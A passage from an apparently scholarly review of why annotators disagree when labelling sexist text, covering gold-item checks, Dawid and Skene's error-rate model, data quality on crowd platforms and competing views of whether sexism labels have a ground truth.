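A test can also be too easy to be informative. Bazaid and Zubiaga chose 450 clear cases as gold items and used them to check the MuDAS annotators. Individual accuracy averaged 98.3%, and the majority label was right every time. If the annotators had been that accurate on all comments, with independent errors, all three would have agreed on about 95% of them, but they agreed on only 65.9%. The check could catch careless annotators, but its results do not carry over to the contested comments.

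A better test uses an expert who has no part in selecting the annotators and does not see their answers. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues, 2026) used this test for hostility to immigrants in German TikTok comments. A first pilot with a single question produced a Fleiss' kappa of only 0.175. The researchers then split the question in two, asking whether a comment referred to immigrants or immigration policy and, if so, whether it portrayed immigrants negatively. Six screened annotators from Prolific reached an alpha between 0.43 and 0.49.

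The expert relabelled 120 comments and matched the majority label on 88.3% of them. Agreement was 96.3% where the annotators had been unanimous and about 72% where they had split. The expert also agreed more with individual annotators (an average kappa of 0.65) than the annotators agreed with one another (0.47). Hakimi and colleagues believe this difference justifies combining the votes.

Their argument can be made more precise. If annotators share nothing except the distinction that the expert draws, their agreement with each other should be roughly the square of their agreement with the expert. Here the square is 0.42, close to the actual agreement of 0.47. For the workers in phase 1 of the hate-speech study, the square is 0.05 and the actual agreement is 0.149. For the majority labels in the main Heriot-Watt study, the square is about 0.07 and the actual agreement is about 0.2, although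 the 0.2 is a rough estimate. In both of those studies, the expert or original labels account for only about a third of the agreement among workers.

### Weighting annotators by their estimated errors

A majority vote gives careful and careless annotators equal weight. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, proposed a way to estimate each person's error rates when nobody knows the right answers. They developed it for medical records, and in one of their examples, five anaesthetists judged whether patients were fit for surgery.

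For yes/no labels, the model assumes that every item has one hidden true label and that each annotator has two error rates, one for missing sexist items and one for flagging others. Researchers call this the two-coin model, as *Error Rate Bounds and Iterative Weighted Majority Voting for Crowdsourcing* (2014) explains, while a simpler one-coin version has a single error rate per annotator. The key assumption, in the account given by *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024), is that annotators' answers are independent once the true label is fixed. The estimates come from repeating two steps:

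1. Start with a guess about each item, such as the share of its annotators who said "sexist". Treat the guesses as probabilities, and use them to estimate how common sexism is and how often each annotator makes each kind of error.
2. Use those estimates to recalculate the probability that each item is sexist. Return to the first step, and stop when the numbers no longer change.

Suppose the model estimates that 30% of items are sexist. Annotator A flags 90% of the sexist items and 10% of the others, while B and C each flag 60% of the sexist items and 40% of the others. On one item, A says "sexist" and the other two say "not sexist". Those three answers have a probability of 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144 if the item is sexist and 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036 if it is not. Multiplying by 0.3 and 0.7, the shares of sexist and other items, gives 0.0432 and 0.0252, so the item has a 63% probability of being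 sexist even though the majority said it was not. An annotator who flags sexist and other items at the same rate gets no weight.

Dawid and Skene's method can improve on a majority vote when some workers click at random, but the probabilities it gives tend to be too extreme. *On the Calibration of Crowdsourcing Aggregators* (Singer, Arab and colleagues, 2026) compared several methods on 39 human-labelled datasets with reference labels. Dawid and Skene's method was overconfident, so labels it gave a 90% probability, for example, were right less than 90% of the time. Majority voting was underconfident, as its labels were right more often than the share of votes for them would suggest.

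Shared errors are one reason for overconfidence. The model treats agreement as evidence of accuracy, so annotators who make the same mistakes look reliable. *When Do Latent Class Models Overstate Accuracy for Binary Classifiers?* (Spencer, 2008) shows that models of this type understate both error rates under fairly general conditions. In one example, 954 graduates of the University of Maryland answered three questions about bad grades, and the researchers could check the answers against university records. The model estimated that 2.1% of those with a D or F had denied it on the first question, but the true figure was 26.2%. Graduates who hid a bad grade on one question often hid it on another, and the model treated their consistent answers as accurate.

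No record like the university register exists for sexism, so a similar error in a sexism dataset could go unnoticed. Walter and Irwig give an example of how ambiguous votes alone can be. Three radiologists read chest X-rays of 1,692 men, and the model's estimated error rates were highest for the second reader. That reader may have been less accurate or used different criteria, or the other two may have made the same mistakes.

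Fitting the model cannot test its assumption that each item has one true label. The model assigns every item to one of two hidden classes and treats the remaining disagreement as error, which *NUTMEG* (2025) and *Beyond Consensus* (2026) both criticise for subjective tasks. Suppose three annotators flag exactly the texts with gendered slurs, two flag exactly the texts with stereotypes, and slurs and stereotypes occur independently. The hidden classes will then separate texts with slurs from texts without them, because that split explains more of the votes. The model will estimate that the first three annotators are perfectly accurate and give the other two no weight, although all five applied a definite standard without error.

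With enough annotators, researchers can test how well the model fits. In this example, they would find that the two outvoted annotators agree with each other far more often than they would if their errors were independent. With three annotators who label everything, the test is impossible. The eight possible patterns of votes provide seven independent proportions, and the model has seven unknowns (two error rates for each annotator and the prevalence). In MuDAS, the same three people labelled every comment in a dialect, so researchers could not test the model's fit this way. Where the test is possible and the model fits, the votes are consistent with two hidden classes, but they don't show that either class is sexism.

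## Why annotators disagree about sexist language

Dawid and Skene's model treats every label that differs from an item's hidden true label as an annotator's error. Some are errors, but annotators can also disagree when all of them have read the text carefully and followed the instructions. Venhoff's *Human Label Variation of Sexism in German Language News Forums* lists the causes that recent research suggests: subjectivity, missing context, poorly described guidelines, annotators' beliefs and backgrounds, inattention and ambiguous texts. These can be reduced to four causes, which produce different patterns in the labels.

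### Four sources of disagreement

| Source | Example | Observation that would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Carelessness or fraud | A worker clicks without reading | The worker gets obvious cases wrong and often changes answers when the same text comes up again |
| Missing context | A reply could be a joke between friends or an attack | Agreement rises when annotators see the whole conversation |
| Different thresholds | Two people rank texts in the same order, but one flags only the worst | Every text that the stricter annotator calls sexist is also sexist to the other |
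| Different ideas of what sexism is | One person looks for slurs, another for stereotypes | Both are consistent over time, but each flags a kind of text that the other does not |

Only carelessness and fraud are clearly errors. Poor guidelines cause disagreement mostly through the last two sources, because a vague definition leaves annotators to use their own threshold or their own idea of sexism.

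Kirk and colleagues attribute the nine grey areas among the suspected labelling mistakes in EDOS partly to missing context, because annotators read the posts in isolation. When a post criticises one woman, it is often unclear whether the writer objects to what she did or is using her to express a view of women in general. Annotators may then fill in the context from their own experience of online sexism or their knowledge of the forum, so two careful people can assume different contexts and label the same post differently.

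Kirk and colleagues also accept that people "may legitimately disagree in where to draw the line", since the limits of sexism are culturally contested. More careful labelling would not remove these differences in people's thresholds and ideas of sexism.

### What the checks on MuDAS rule out

Bazaid and Zubiaga tested the annotators of MuDAS, the Arabic dataset, for carelessness and published their individual votes. In the first pilot, on Prolific, they selected participants only by where they lived, and some participants' labels differed markedly from the rest. They then required nationality, country of birth and current residence to match the dialect. After three pilot rounds, they chose two men and one woman for each dialect, all aged 20 to 31. This selection probably narrowed the range of views before the main labelling began.

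The nine annotators averaged 98.3% accuracy on the hidden test comments with clear answers, and none scored below 95.3%. From the fourth batch on, each session also repeated one comment from an earlier batch, and annotators gave the same answer as before 93.4% of the time. Yet Fleiss' kappa was only 0.532, 34.1% of comments were contested, and individual annotators called between 32.4% and 55.3% of comments sexist.

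These checks rule out random clicking, which would give about 50% accuracy on the clear comments. They also limit how much of the disagreement can come from slips and changes of mind. When annotators saw a comment again, they gave the same answer 93.4% of the time. If all three speakers of a dialect had the same settled view of every comment and departed from it only by accident, pairs of them would agree equally often, but they agreed only 77.3% of the time. Slips therefore explain about 7 of the 23 percentage points of disagreement, and most of the rest must come from lasting differences between people. However, the 93.4% is based on only 32 repeated comments per annotator, and anyone who remembered a comment would look more consistent than they were.

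The checks do not rule out the other three sources. As Bazaid and Zubiaga point out, the test comments are clear cases, so they do not test how annotators judge borderline ones. Strict and lenient annotators would both pass, and so would someone who counts open insults as sexist but not religious advice about modesty. An annotator who lacks context can also make the same wrong guess about a comment twice.

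The published rates give a rough estimate of how much of the disagreement could come from annotators using different thresholds for calling a comment sexist. If two annotators rank comments identically from least to most sexist, the share of comments they disagree on equals the difference between the shares they label "sexist". The last row of the table averages this difference over the three pairs of annotators in each dialect.

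| | Saudi | Egyptian | Moroccan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contested comments | 37.8% | 29.5% | 34.8% |
| Disagreement between pairs | 25.2% | 19.7% | 23.2% |
| Lowest and highest "sexist" rate | 36.7% and 49.2% | 32.4% and 36.2% | 33.2% and 55.3% |
| Disagreement from thresholds alone | 8.3% | 2.5% | 14.7% |

Different thresholds for calling a comment sexist could account for well over half of the disagreement among the Moroccan annotators. They could explain very little of it among the Egyptians, who labeled similar numbers of comments sexist but often chose different ones. After subtracting another 7 points for slips, about half of the Egyptian disagreement remains. It must come from different ideas of sexism or different guesses about context, but these figures don't show how much comes from each. Some of the difference in how often the Moroccan annotators labeled comments sexist may also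 reflect broader ideas of sexism rather than lower thresholds, since either would raise an annotator's rate.

### Kinds of sexism that divide annotators

If annotators have different ideas of sexism, they should disagree more about some kinds of text than others. *Explaining Matters* (Khan, Jhumka and Pergola, 2025) looks for this pattern in EDOS, a dataset that divides sexist texts into 11 subcategories. For each subcategory, it counts how often a text's three annotators all chose the same label and how often they chose three different ones. The table shows the results for seven of the 11 subcategories.

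| Subcategory of the final label | Texts | All three agreed | Three different answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Casual use of slurs and insults | 910 | 28.9% | 21.5% |
| Incitement to harm | 363 | 19.8% | 39.1% |
| Descriptive attacks | 1,024 | 17.9% | 32.1% |
| Threats of harm | 80 | 16.2% | 43.7% |
| Gender differences and stereotypes | 596 | 6.8% | 62.1% |
| Condescending explanations or advice | 68 | 2.9% | 57.4% |
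| Backhanded compliments | 91 | 0% | 79.1% |

Khan and colleagues conclude that full agreement is a sign of explicit sexism, and that it is rare because the subtler kinds are so subjective. The top and bottom of the table fit this conclusion. Anyone can look for a slur, but a backhanded compliment sounds friendly and is sexist only because of what it implies about women.

However, these figures measure agreement on the exact subcategory, not on whether a text is sexist. Three women who all considered a text sexist but chose different subcategories would count as complete disagreement. Annotators may therefore have often agreed that backhanded compliments were sexist, despite the 0% agreement on that subcategory. Threats are usually explicit, yet annotators fully agreed on only 16.2% of them, perhaps because threatening harm and encouraging it are hard to tell apart. Stereotypes also overlap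 with descriptive attacks, which differ mainly in being openly negative.

Dutta and colleagues note in their review that using many categories may lower agreement, because annotators bring different experiences and values to each distinction. One team they describe held several rounds of discussion and gave annotators an "unclear" label to use when they disagreed.

Experts also decided many of these labels, because under the EDOS procedure an expert chose the subcategory when no two annotators chose the same one. This happened for about 72 of the 91 backhanded compliments. Kirk and colleagues have published every annotator's votes, so anyone could merge the 11 subcategories and count how often annotators disagreed on whether each kind of text was sexist. Until someone does, the table is better evidence of which categories annotators confuse than of which texts they hesitate to call sexist.

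### Gender, politics and beliefs

The evidence that men and women label sexism differently is weak. In the main Heriot-Watt study, the gender effect was not significant after correction for multiple tests, and Hettiachchi and colleagues found no significant difference in accuracy. *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (2025) compares two regression models of sexism labels, one that uses only annotators' demographics and one that also allows for differences between individual tweets and annotators. The second model fits much better, and gender has no significant effect in it.

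In that model, most of the variation comes from differences between tweets. The estimated variance between tweets is 33.72, which means that an increase of one standard deviation would multiply the odds of a "sexist" label by about 330. The estimate may be this high partly because each tweet had few labels. Even so, the result differs sharply from Heriot-Watt, where an alpha of 0.02 means that the text had almost no influence on the label.

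Biester, Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing the Effects of Annotator Gender Across NLP Tasks*, also found few differences between men and women. They compared answers on four tasks: rating emotions in headlines, judging the similarity of words, rating sentiment and judging whether a writer believes a statement. They repeatedly shuffled annotators between the two groups to estimate how large a gap would arise by chance. The only clear difference was that men gave more middling sentiment ratings. Neither gender agreed better with its own members than with the other. None of the tasks concerned sexism, and they warn against generalising from these four. Their results make a general difference in labelling habits unlikely, but women's experience of sexism could still affect how they label it.

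Two Arabic datasets appear to show that annotators' gender affects their labels, but their annotation teams are too small to establish this. In *Let-Mi* (Mulki and Ghanem, 2021), two women and a man labelled replies to women journalists in Lebanon. The women's kappa with each other was 0.862, and their kappas with the man were 0.816 and 0.808. Mulki and Ghanem attribute some of the disagreement to gender and give examples in which the women recognised a violent threat that the man classified differently. Because the team had only one man, the effect of his gender cannot be separated from the effects of his other characteristics.

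For *ArMIS*, Almanea and Poesio (2022) chose annotators with different religious views. A liberal woman, a moderate woman and a conservative man labelled 964 Arabic tweets as misogynistic or not. Kappa was 0.572 between the two women, 0.552 between the moderate woman and the conservative man, and 0.444 between the liberal woman and the conservative man. The moderate woman agreed with the man almost as often as with the other woman, and agreement was lowest between the two people furthest apart in belief. This suggests that belief matters more than gender, and Almanea and Poesio report a significant effect of belief. However, these three comparisons include only one person for each belief.

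Chulvi, Fontanella and colleagues ran a larger test in Spain, reported in *Social or Individual Disagreement*. They asked 76 psychology students in a silent classroom to judge 210 jokes from a dataset whose annotators had found prejudice against women in all of them. The students said whether each joke was sexist, whether it was funny and how offensive it was. They then answered questions about their politics and their hostile neosexism, the resentment of feminism that Jiang and colleagues also measured.

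Students with higher neosexism scores called fewer jokes sexist, but the correlation was only 0.234, so the scores explain about 5% of the variation between students. Twenty-nine of the 76 students didn't fit the expected pattern, including 17 who had low neosexism scores but recognised relatively little sexism. These 17 also tended to find the jokes funnier. Chulvi and colleagues infer that some people who support feminism still believe humour does no harm. A questionnaire about feminism would not measure that difference in ideas of sexism.

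Chulvi and colleagues also argue that disagreement is social rather than individual because it stopped growing once a group had about 12 members. This does not follow, because they drew random groups of different sizes from the same 76 students. Whatever causes the disagreement, average agreement between pairs should be about the same in a random group of three as in one of 45, and larger groups only make the estimate more precise. Their finding that annotators with some combinations of attitude and behaviour agreed closely with one another is also partly circular. They formed the groups using the labels themselves, and people who call nearly every joke sexist are bound to agree.

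The size of the effect also depends on what the annotators are judging. Chulvi and colleagues describe an earlier study of tweets about Brexit in which three people from immigrant backgrounds all marked several tweets as racist, while three others marked none of those tweets as racist. Overall, beliefs seem to influence labels more reliably than gender does, as they did in the Heriot-Watt study, but they explain only a small part of the differences between individuals.

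### Why agreement is higher in some datasets

Agreement on sexism and misogyny varies enormously between datasets.

| Dataset | Annotators | Texts | Chance-corrected agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let-Mi | 3 native speakers, briefed on local expressions | 6,603 replies to women journalists | 0.83 |
| MuDAS | 3 selected crowd workers per dialect | 6,731 YouTube comments | 0.53 |
| ArMIS | 3 people with different religious views | 964 tweets, found by keyword | 0.53 |
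| Chulvi and colleagues | 76 students | 210 sexist jokes | about 0.13 |
| Heriot-Watt pilot | 41 crowd workers | 400 posts | 0.11 |
| Heriot-Watt main study | 43 crowd workers | 1,600 posts | 0.02 |

The datasets labeled by small trained teams differ from those labeled by crowds in several other ways that also affect agreement, so the type of annotator may not fully explain why the teams agree more.

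Training is the most obvious difference. Mulki and Ghanem gave their annotators definitions of seven kinds of misogyny and explained phrases that look harmless but were insults during the Lebanese protests of 2019. The word for an oak tree, for example, was an insult that came from an idiom for calling someone a liar. The briefing gave the annotators context an outsider would lack, but it also taught them to read such phrases the same way. High agreement after training shows that people can learn a rule, but it doesn't show that untrained readers would share that rule.

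Agreement within a team of three is also weak evidence of how much a wider group would disagree. Agreement between pairs of ArMIS annotators ranged from 0.444 to 0.572, so replacing one person could change the result noticeably. Almanea and Poesio suggest that whether a team agrees depends on whether its members' biases happen to match. This would explain why some studies report high agreement and others low, but it is hard to test because most datasets record nothing about their annotators.

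Agreement also depends on which texts are chosen. Let-Mi contains only direct replies to seven journalists, so the annotators always knew who the target was, and about 71% of the replies were to the same woman. Nearly half of the replies were misogynistic, and about three quarters of these were categorized as insults with no larger purpose. Such a uniform set is probably easier to label consistently than one that mixes jokes, arguments and advice. Some dataset builders also remove difficult texts. Bazaid and Zubiaga mention an Algerian dataset whose creators kept only the comments on which all three annotators agreed.

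Even careful annotators can disagree about difficult texts. In *Two Centuries of Sexism in British Parliament*, Khursheed, Sawkar and KhudaBukhsh (2026) had two researchers label 300 speeches from debates related to women's suffrage. The speeches had a median length of 890 words and often used archaic English. Each researcher spent about eight minutes per speech and could read up to five speeches before and after it. They reached a kappa of 0.644 on whether a speaker supported women's political rights, but agreed only moderately on whether a speech contained hostile or benevolent sexism. Carelessness is unlikely to explain this disagreement, and the neighbouring speeches supplied much of the missing context.

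The choice of coefficient can affect reported agreement as much as the choice of annotators. Chulvi and colleagues report a Gwet's AC1 of 0.631 for their students. About 82% of the students' labels were "sexist", as expected for a collection of sexist jokes. With labels this unbalanced, their published agreement of 74.1% gives a Fleiss' kappa of only about 0.13. With evenly balanced labels, it would give 0.48. The students and the Heriot-Watt pilot workers therefore have nearly the same chance-corrected agreement, but for different reasons. The students usually gave the same answer, but nearly all their texts were of one kind, while the pilot workers labelled more varied texts and disagreed far more often.

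Let-Mi's agreement coefficient of 0.83 is for a question with eight possible answers, while the other figures in the table are for yes/no questions. Having more answers usually lowers the coefficient, because disagreements about the kind of misogyny also count, so the number of answers does not explain why Let-Mi's is so high.

### Whether the Heriot-Watt crowd data were simply poor

An alpha of 0.02 is so far below these other figures that bad data may explain it better than disagreement about sexism. Kay's (2025) *Why you shouldn’t trust data collected on MTurk* makes this more plausible. Kay gave people 27 pairs of statements with opposite meanings, such as "I talk a lot" and "I rarely talk". Answers to the two statements should correlate negatively, because people who agree with one should tend to disagree with the other. Most pairs did correlate negatively among 100 people from Prolific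 and 100 from Connect, another recruitment platform. But in two Mechanical Turk samples, of 400 and 600 people, over 96% of the pairs correlated positively, and screening people with common attention checks did not solve the problem.

Random clicking alone would bring these correlations close to zero, so a positive correlation suggests that many people gave similar answers regardless of the question, for example by agreeing with everything. In a sexism task, workers with this habit might call nearly every text sexist, or nearly none. Their labels would lower alpha and could look like extreme differences in threshold.

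Cuskley and Sulik (2024), in *The Burden for High-Quality Online Data Collection Lies With Researchers*, argue that the platform itself is not to blame. They say that good online data require considerable work and expertise, and that collecting them properly can cost as much as a study in person. MuDAS partly supports their view, since its annotators were also crowd workers, though from Prolific, and went through three pilot rounds and regular checks. Jiang and colleagues describe a much simpler safeguard for attentiveness, a record of approved tasks. Approval shows that earlier clients accepted a worker's answers, which is weak evidence of careful reading when clients cannot easily tell whether an answer is wrong.

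Some workers may also have copied their labels from a language model. This kind of fraud would probably raise alpha, because the same or similar models would tend to give the same labels. Widespread copying is therefore hard to reconcile with an alpha of 0.02, although it could be a serious problem in a dataset with suspiciously high agreement.

The share of random labels needed to explain the low agreement depends on how well sincere workers would have agreed. The earlier estimate of 80% for the main study assumed that they would match the trained DOM annotators, which is generous. Untrained internet users in Ross and colleagues' survey reached an alpha between 0.18 and 0.29 on hate speech. If the sincere Heriot-Watt workers agreed about as well, random labels would make up 22% to 38% of the pilot's labels and 67% to 74% of the main study's.

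The drop in agreement between the two Heriot-Watt studies also points to poor data. Both teams recruited workers on the same terms, but alpha fell from 0.11 in the pilot to 0.02 in the main study. A difference in who took part, or in how carefully they worked, is a more likely cause than a change in people's ideas of sexism. The main study added texts from DOM, but these were only a quarter of the total. If the workers had matched the pilot on the EDOS texts and shown no agreement at all on the others, alpha would still have been about 0.08.

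There is also evidence that not all the workers were careless. The majority labels matched the original ones better than shuffled labels would have, so at least some workers were responding to the texts. Jiang and colleagues also found that workers with high neosexism scores called fewer texts sexist, which is hard to explain by a habit of agreeing with everything. Agreeing with any statement on the original scale raises the score, so workers with that habit would get high scores, but they would probably call more texts sexist as well.

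Poor data therefore seem the most likely reason alpha fell as low as 0.02, but better data would probably not have brought it near Krippendorff's cut-offs. The MuDAS annotators passed every check and still reached only 0.53, and people without their training or selection would probably agree less.

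## Whether sexism is a category that a label can get right or wrong

Some researchers take disagreement among careful annotators as a sign that sexism has no ground truth. If they are right, a majority label on a contested text is neither right nor wrong, and an outvoted annotator has not made a mistake.

### Reliability and validity

Labels are reliable if other annotators would produce the same ones, and valid if they measure what they are supposed to measure. Artstein and Poesio call reliability a prerequisite for demonstrating validity, because inconsistent labels mean that some annotators are wrong or that the categories do not suit the data. But agreement does not guarantee validity, because two observers can share a prejudice and both be wrong.

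In a hypothetical society, a woman needs her husband's permission to take a job, and everyone, including the women, considers this harmless. Annotators from this society label a set of comments and agree on every one. They label crude insults sexist and "A good wife asks before she applies" not sexist, so alpha is 1. Most outsiders would say the labels on comments about permission are wrong, and the society's own members might say so a century later.

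If untrained people looked at X-rays, half of which showed a broken bone, and each person was right 57% of the time, any two of them would agree on about 51% of the X-rays. Alpha would be 0.02, as in the main Heriot-Watt study, even though each bone is either broken or not. If their errors were independent, a majority vote of 101 such people would be right about 92% of the time, by the jury theorem.

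Annotators can reach an alpha of 1 with wrong labels, or an alpha near zero on a question that has a correct answer. Neither possibility shows that a sexism label can be right or wrong in the way a diagnosis of a broken bone can. A surgeon can check the bone without relying on anyone's reading of the X-ray, but nobody has a comparable check for sexism.

### The argument from low agreement

The argument against a ground truth has two premises and a conclusion:

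1. Competent judges of a real category agree about what belongs to it.
2. Annotators do not agree about which texts are sexist.
3. Therefore, there is no real category of sexist texts for a majority label to capture.

Cercas Curry, Abercrombie and Talat (2024) complain in *Subjective Isms?* that researchers have reasoned in roughly this way about sexism, racism and similar prejudices. The argument needs a further premise that the annotators were competent, because its current premises also allow the conclusion that they were not.

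The premise about competent judges is too strong as it stands, because competent judges can disagree about hard cases of a real category. Cabitza, Campagner and Basile (2023), in *Toward a Perspectivist Turn in Ground Truthing for Predictive Computing*, describe a study in which 13 experts diagnosed 427 radiological images. Their average alpha was 0.76, and none of them matched the majority on more than 89% of the images. Parkinson's disease is real, but in another study they cite, experts disagreed more than half the time when identifying it, and group discussion did not remove all the disagreement.

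A weaker, more plausible premise is that competent judges agree on clear cases, and well above chance overall. The radiologists meet this standard and the Heriot-Watt crowd does not. But the original EDOS annotators reached an alpha of about 0.6 on posts from the same dataset, so the crowd's near-zero alpha is better evidence about the crowd than about sexism. A defender of the argument could reply that the trained annotators had merely learned the same convention. That may be true, but then the dispute is about what their agreement means, and the crowd's low alpha does not help settle it.

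Annotators disagree about many texts, but not all. Samory and colleagues had five crowd workers label each of 764 statements from psychological questionnaires about sexism and gender roles. The majority gave the expected answer for 743 of them, or 97%, and they conclude that there are statements almost everyone would call sexist. The figure slightly overstates the consensus because it counts majorities rather than individual answers. If all the statements were equally hard, workers who each gave the expected answer 85% of the time would produce the same figure. The workers had also passed a screening test, and the statements are unusually explicit because psychologists wrote them for questionnaires.

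A category can have both clear and borderline cases. "Tall" has no exact lower limit, but a man of two metres is tall, and a vote that he is not would be wrong. If sexism is similar, a majority label can be right or wrong about some texts, while others have no correct answer. *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues, 2024) defends a similarly limited claim, that ground truth is sometimes missing, either because the instructions leave the task unclear or because reasonable people who understand the task still disagree.

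The remaining premise is that the annotators were competent, and the X-ray comparison doesn't help to assess it. A reader of X-rays is competent if their answers match what surgeons find. Competence in judging sexism depends on what sexism is, and researchers have given at least five different answers to that question.

### Sexism as a matter of social norms

Cercas Curry and two colleagues, including Abercrombie, who also led the Heriot-Watt pilot, argue that sexism has a ground truth because stereotypes are social facts. People form stereotypes collectively, and researchers can catalogue the ones that circulate in a culture. On this view, whether a text relies on a stereotype is the same for every reader, even though some find the text more offensive than others do. Annotators who seem to disagree about sexism would then actually be disagreeing about how much a text offends them. They recommend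 labelling sexism and offensiveness separately, and asking whether a text refers to a stereotype about a group.

This account can explain how most people might miss a real instance of sexism. Some stereotypes sound like praise, and others sound scientific, such as the claim that evolution made women more nurturing. People may also avoid calling a statement sexist if they agree with it, because the word would then apply to them too. This fits the finding at Heriot-Watt that workers who resented feminism used the label less often.

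The claim about offence has less support. The survey by Ross and colleagues asked about hate speech and offensiveness separately, and alpha was still below 0.3 on both questions. This does not refute the claim, because hate speech is different from the presence of a stereotype, but asking about offence separately was not enough to produce agreement in that survey.

Whether a unanimous label can be wrong depends on the role culture plays in sexism. In the imaginary society, everyone believes that wives should ask permission, so annotators all label comments that say so as not sexist. If culture only determines which stereotypes exist, those comments are still sexist, and the unanimous vote shows only how entrenched the stereotype is. Cercas Curry and colleagues say something close to this when they call uniform belief the essence of a stereotype. But they also describe sexism as a social norm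 that changes with society and whose limits communities negotiate. If a society's norms determine what counts as sexist, its unanimous verdict cannot be wrong, and the ground truth is just majority opinion on a larger scale.

If stereotypes are the relevant facts, a majority label is evidence about a culture, like several residents' answers to a question about local custom. The label is only as reliable as the annotators' knowledge of that culture, so an outvoted annotator can be right. Cercas Curry and colleagues say that the limits of sexism are fuzzy and that it is probably impossible to recruit people who would recognise every instance. A dataset could therefore have a ground truth that its builders cannot fully determine.

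### The label as a decision under a written rule

Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) do not think hate speech has a single objective truth, but *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* shows how a label can still be correct. The paper distinguishes descriptive annotation, in which a dataset's builders ask annotators for their own views, from prescriptive annotation, in which the builders write down one view of the category and ask annotators to apply it. A prescriptive label is correct if the text meets the written criteria. Similarly, people invented football's offside rule, but whether a player was offside is a matter of fact.

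Röttger and colleagues tested how much the instructions matter. They randomly divided 60 annotators into three groups of 20, and each group labelled the same 200 tweets as hateful or not.

| Instructions | Percentage agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Does it meet the criteria for hate speech? Short definition only | 72.5% | 0.15 |
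| Does it meet the criteria for hate speech? Detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

The short definition made no useful difference, but the detailed guidelines raised kappa to nearly 0.8. The table's figures imply that the less common label, presumably "hateful", made up about 17% of answers in the group with guidelines and about 20% in the other two. The guidelines therefore changed which tweets people gave this label much more than they changed how many.

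This is a problem for the argument that low agreement proves there is no category. The tweets were the same, so if a low kappa proved that no category existed, the guidelines must have created one. Röttger and colleagues could accept that, since a written rule does create a category. The experiment does not show that the rule described hate speech well, and it tested only one set of guidelines on 200 tweets.

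Högberg, Johnson and Wagstaff (2026), in *Position*, argue that people construct every ground truth, even in physical science. One of their examples is a model that sorted the surface of Mars into 14 types of terrain with 74% accuracy. Its developers then regrouped the same pixels into five types, and a new model reached 92%. Which set of types is right depends on what the map is for, but once the types are fixed, a pixel can still have the wrong label.

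Written rules suit platforms, which have to apply one policy to everyone. *On the Challenges of Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2023) likewise recommends the prescriptive approach for content moderation. In 2021, a whistleblower leaked 300 pages of guidelines for Facebook's moderators. Critics also have something definite to object to when a rule is written down.

The weakness is that a label can follow the rule and still be wrong about sexism. The imaginary society could write its belief about wives into the guidelines, and every label that followed them would count as correct. Röttger and colleagues acknowledge that someone has to choose which view the guidelines express, and that the choice may ignore people outside the majority. They also concede that no guidelines cover every text, so annotators sometimes have to use their own judgement.

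The wording of the question can also change the answer. Fleisig and colleagues describe an experiment in which people judging outfits against a dress code were less willing to say that an outfit broke the code than to say that it had the prohibited features. If the same is true of sexism, asking "Does this post break our policy?" will produce fewer positive labels than a checklist of the policy's criteria. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) proposes that annotators record which guideline they applied to each text, which would at least show where their reasoning differed.

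When annotators apply a written rule, the majority vote is an estimate of how the rule applies to the text. A split vote means that someone misapplied the rule or that the rule has a gap, and counting votes does not show which. It makes more sense to have someone who knows the rule examine the text, as was done for EDOS.

### Several legitimate judgements

Cabitza and colleagues reject the assumption that each item has only one correct interpretation. Their view, perspectivism, has a weak and a strong version. Weak perspectivism means collecting many labels per item, possibly from varied people, but researchers may still combine them into one, for example by requiring a large majority. Strong perspectivism means keeping all the labels when training and testing a model. *Who Decides What Is Harmful?* (2026), a study of moderation, treats every annotation as a valid expression of a person's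 perspective.

Chulvi and colleagues base a similar view on a distinction from social psychology. Some tasks have a correct answer and measure ability. In others, which they call opinion tasks, society does not recognise a correct answer, and a person's answer places them on one side of a social conflict. They class labelling sexism as an opinion task, so an annotator who calls a joke harmless has taken a side rather than made a mistake.

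Perspectivists can explain why careful people continue to disagree without calling one side incompetent. But Cabitza and colleagues support their case partly with medical examples, which show only that disagreement contains information. Thirteen radiologists may disagree because an image is ambiguous, which is useful to know, but the patient's diagnosis may still have only one correct answer. The claim that sexism has no single truth needs a separate argument, for example that people weigh respect, freedom and tradition differently and that no fact determines the right weights.

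Cercas Curry and colleagues object that treating every view as valid gives equal standing to every position on sexism, including sexist ones. Most perspectivists would presumably reject some labels, but then they have to say which. Fleisig and colleagues give the example of a painting of a bird, for which "painting" and "bird" are reasonable labels and "cat" is not. Researchers seldom state which labels are reasonable for sexism. Carelessness raises the same problem, because somebody who clicks without reading has no perspective on the text. Fleisig and colleagues suggest repeating texts, as was done for MuDAS, to remove careless annotators without removing dissenters.

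The imaginary society is also a problem for perspectivists. Its annotators all give the same answers, so there is no disagreement to preserve. Perspectivists could criticise the labels only by bringing in people from elsewhere, and they would need a reason to think those people's views were relevant.

For a perspectivist, a majority label is the result of a small poll, so it can be right or wrong about what a population thinks but not about sexism itself. By that standard, most sexism datasets are poor polls. Röttger and colleagues estimate that a representative picture of opinion on one text takes dozens or even hundreds of people. One study of toxic language recruited 641 annotators but could cover only 15 texts. Fleisig and colleagues add that Mechanical Turk workers in the United States are younger and more often white than the general population.

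### The judgement of those whom sexism targets

Standpoint theory, which the philosopher Sandra Harding helped to develop, holds that people's social position affects what they can know. As Jiang and colleagues summarise it, the theory claims that only people with relevant experience can recognise subtle forms of abusive language, such as stereotypes and small everyday slights. Unlike perspectivism, this implies that there is something to recognise, and that some annotators recognise it better than others.

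Majority voting can then fail badly. If a fifth of the population can recognise a certain kind of sexism and everyone else misses it, the majority of a random group of five will label such a text "sexist" only about 6% of the time. In MuDAS, two men and one woman annotated each dialect, so whenever the woman disagreed with both men, the majority label was the men's answer. *The Value of Disagreement in AI Design, Evaluation, and Alignment* (Fazelpour and Fleisher, 2025) argues more generally that majority voting may discard the answers of the people who know most.

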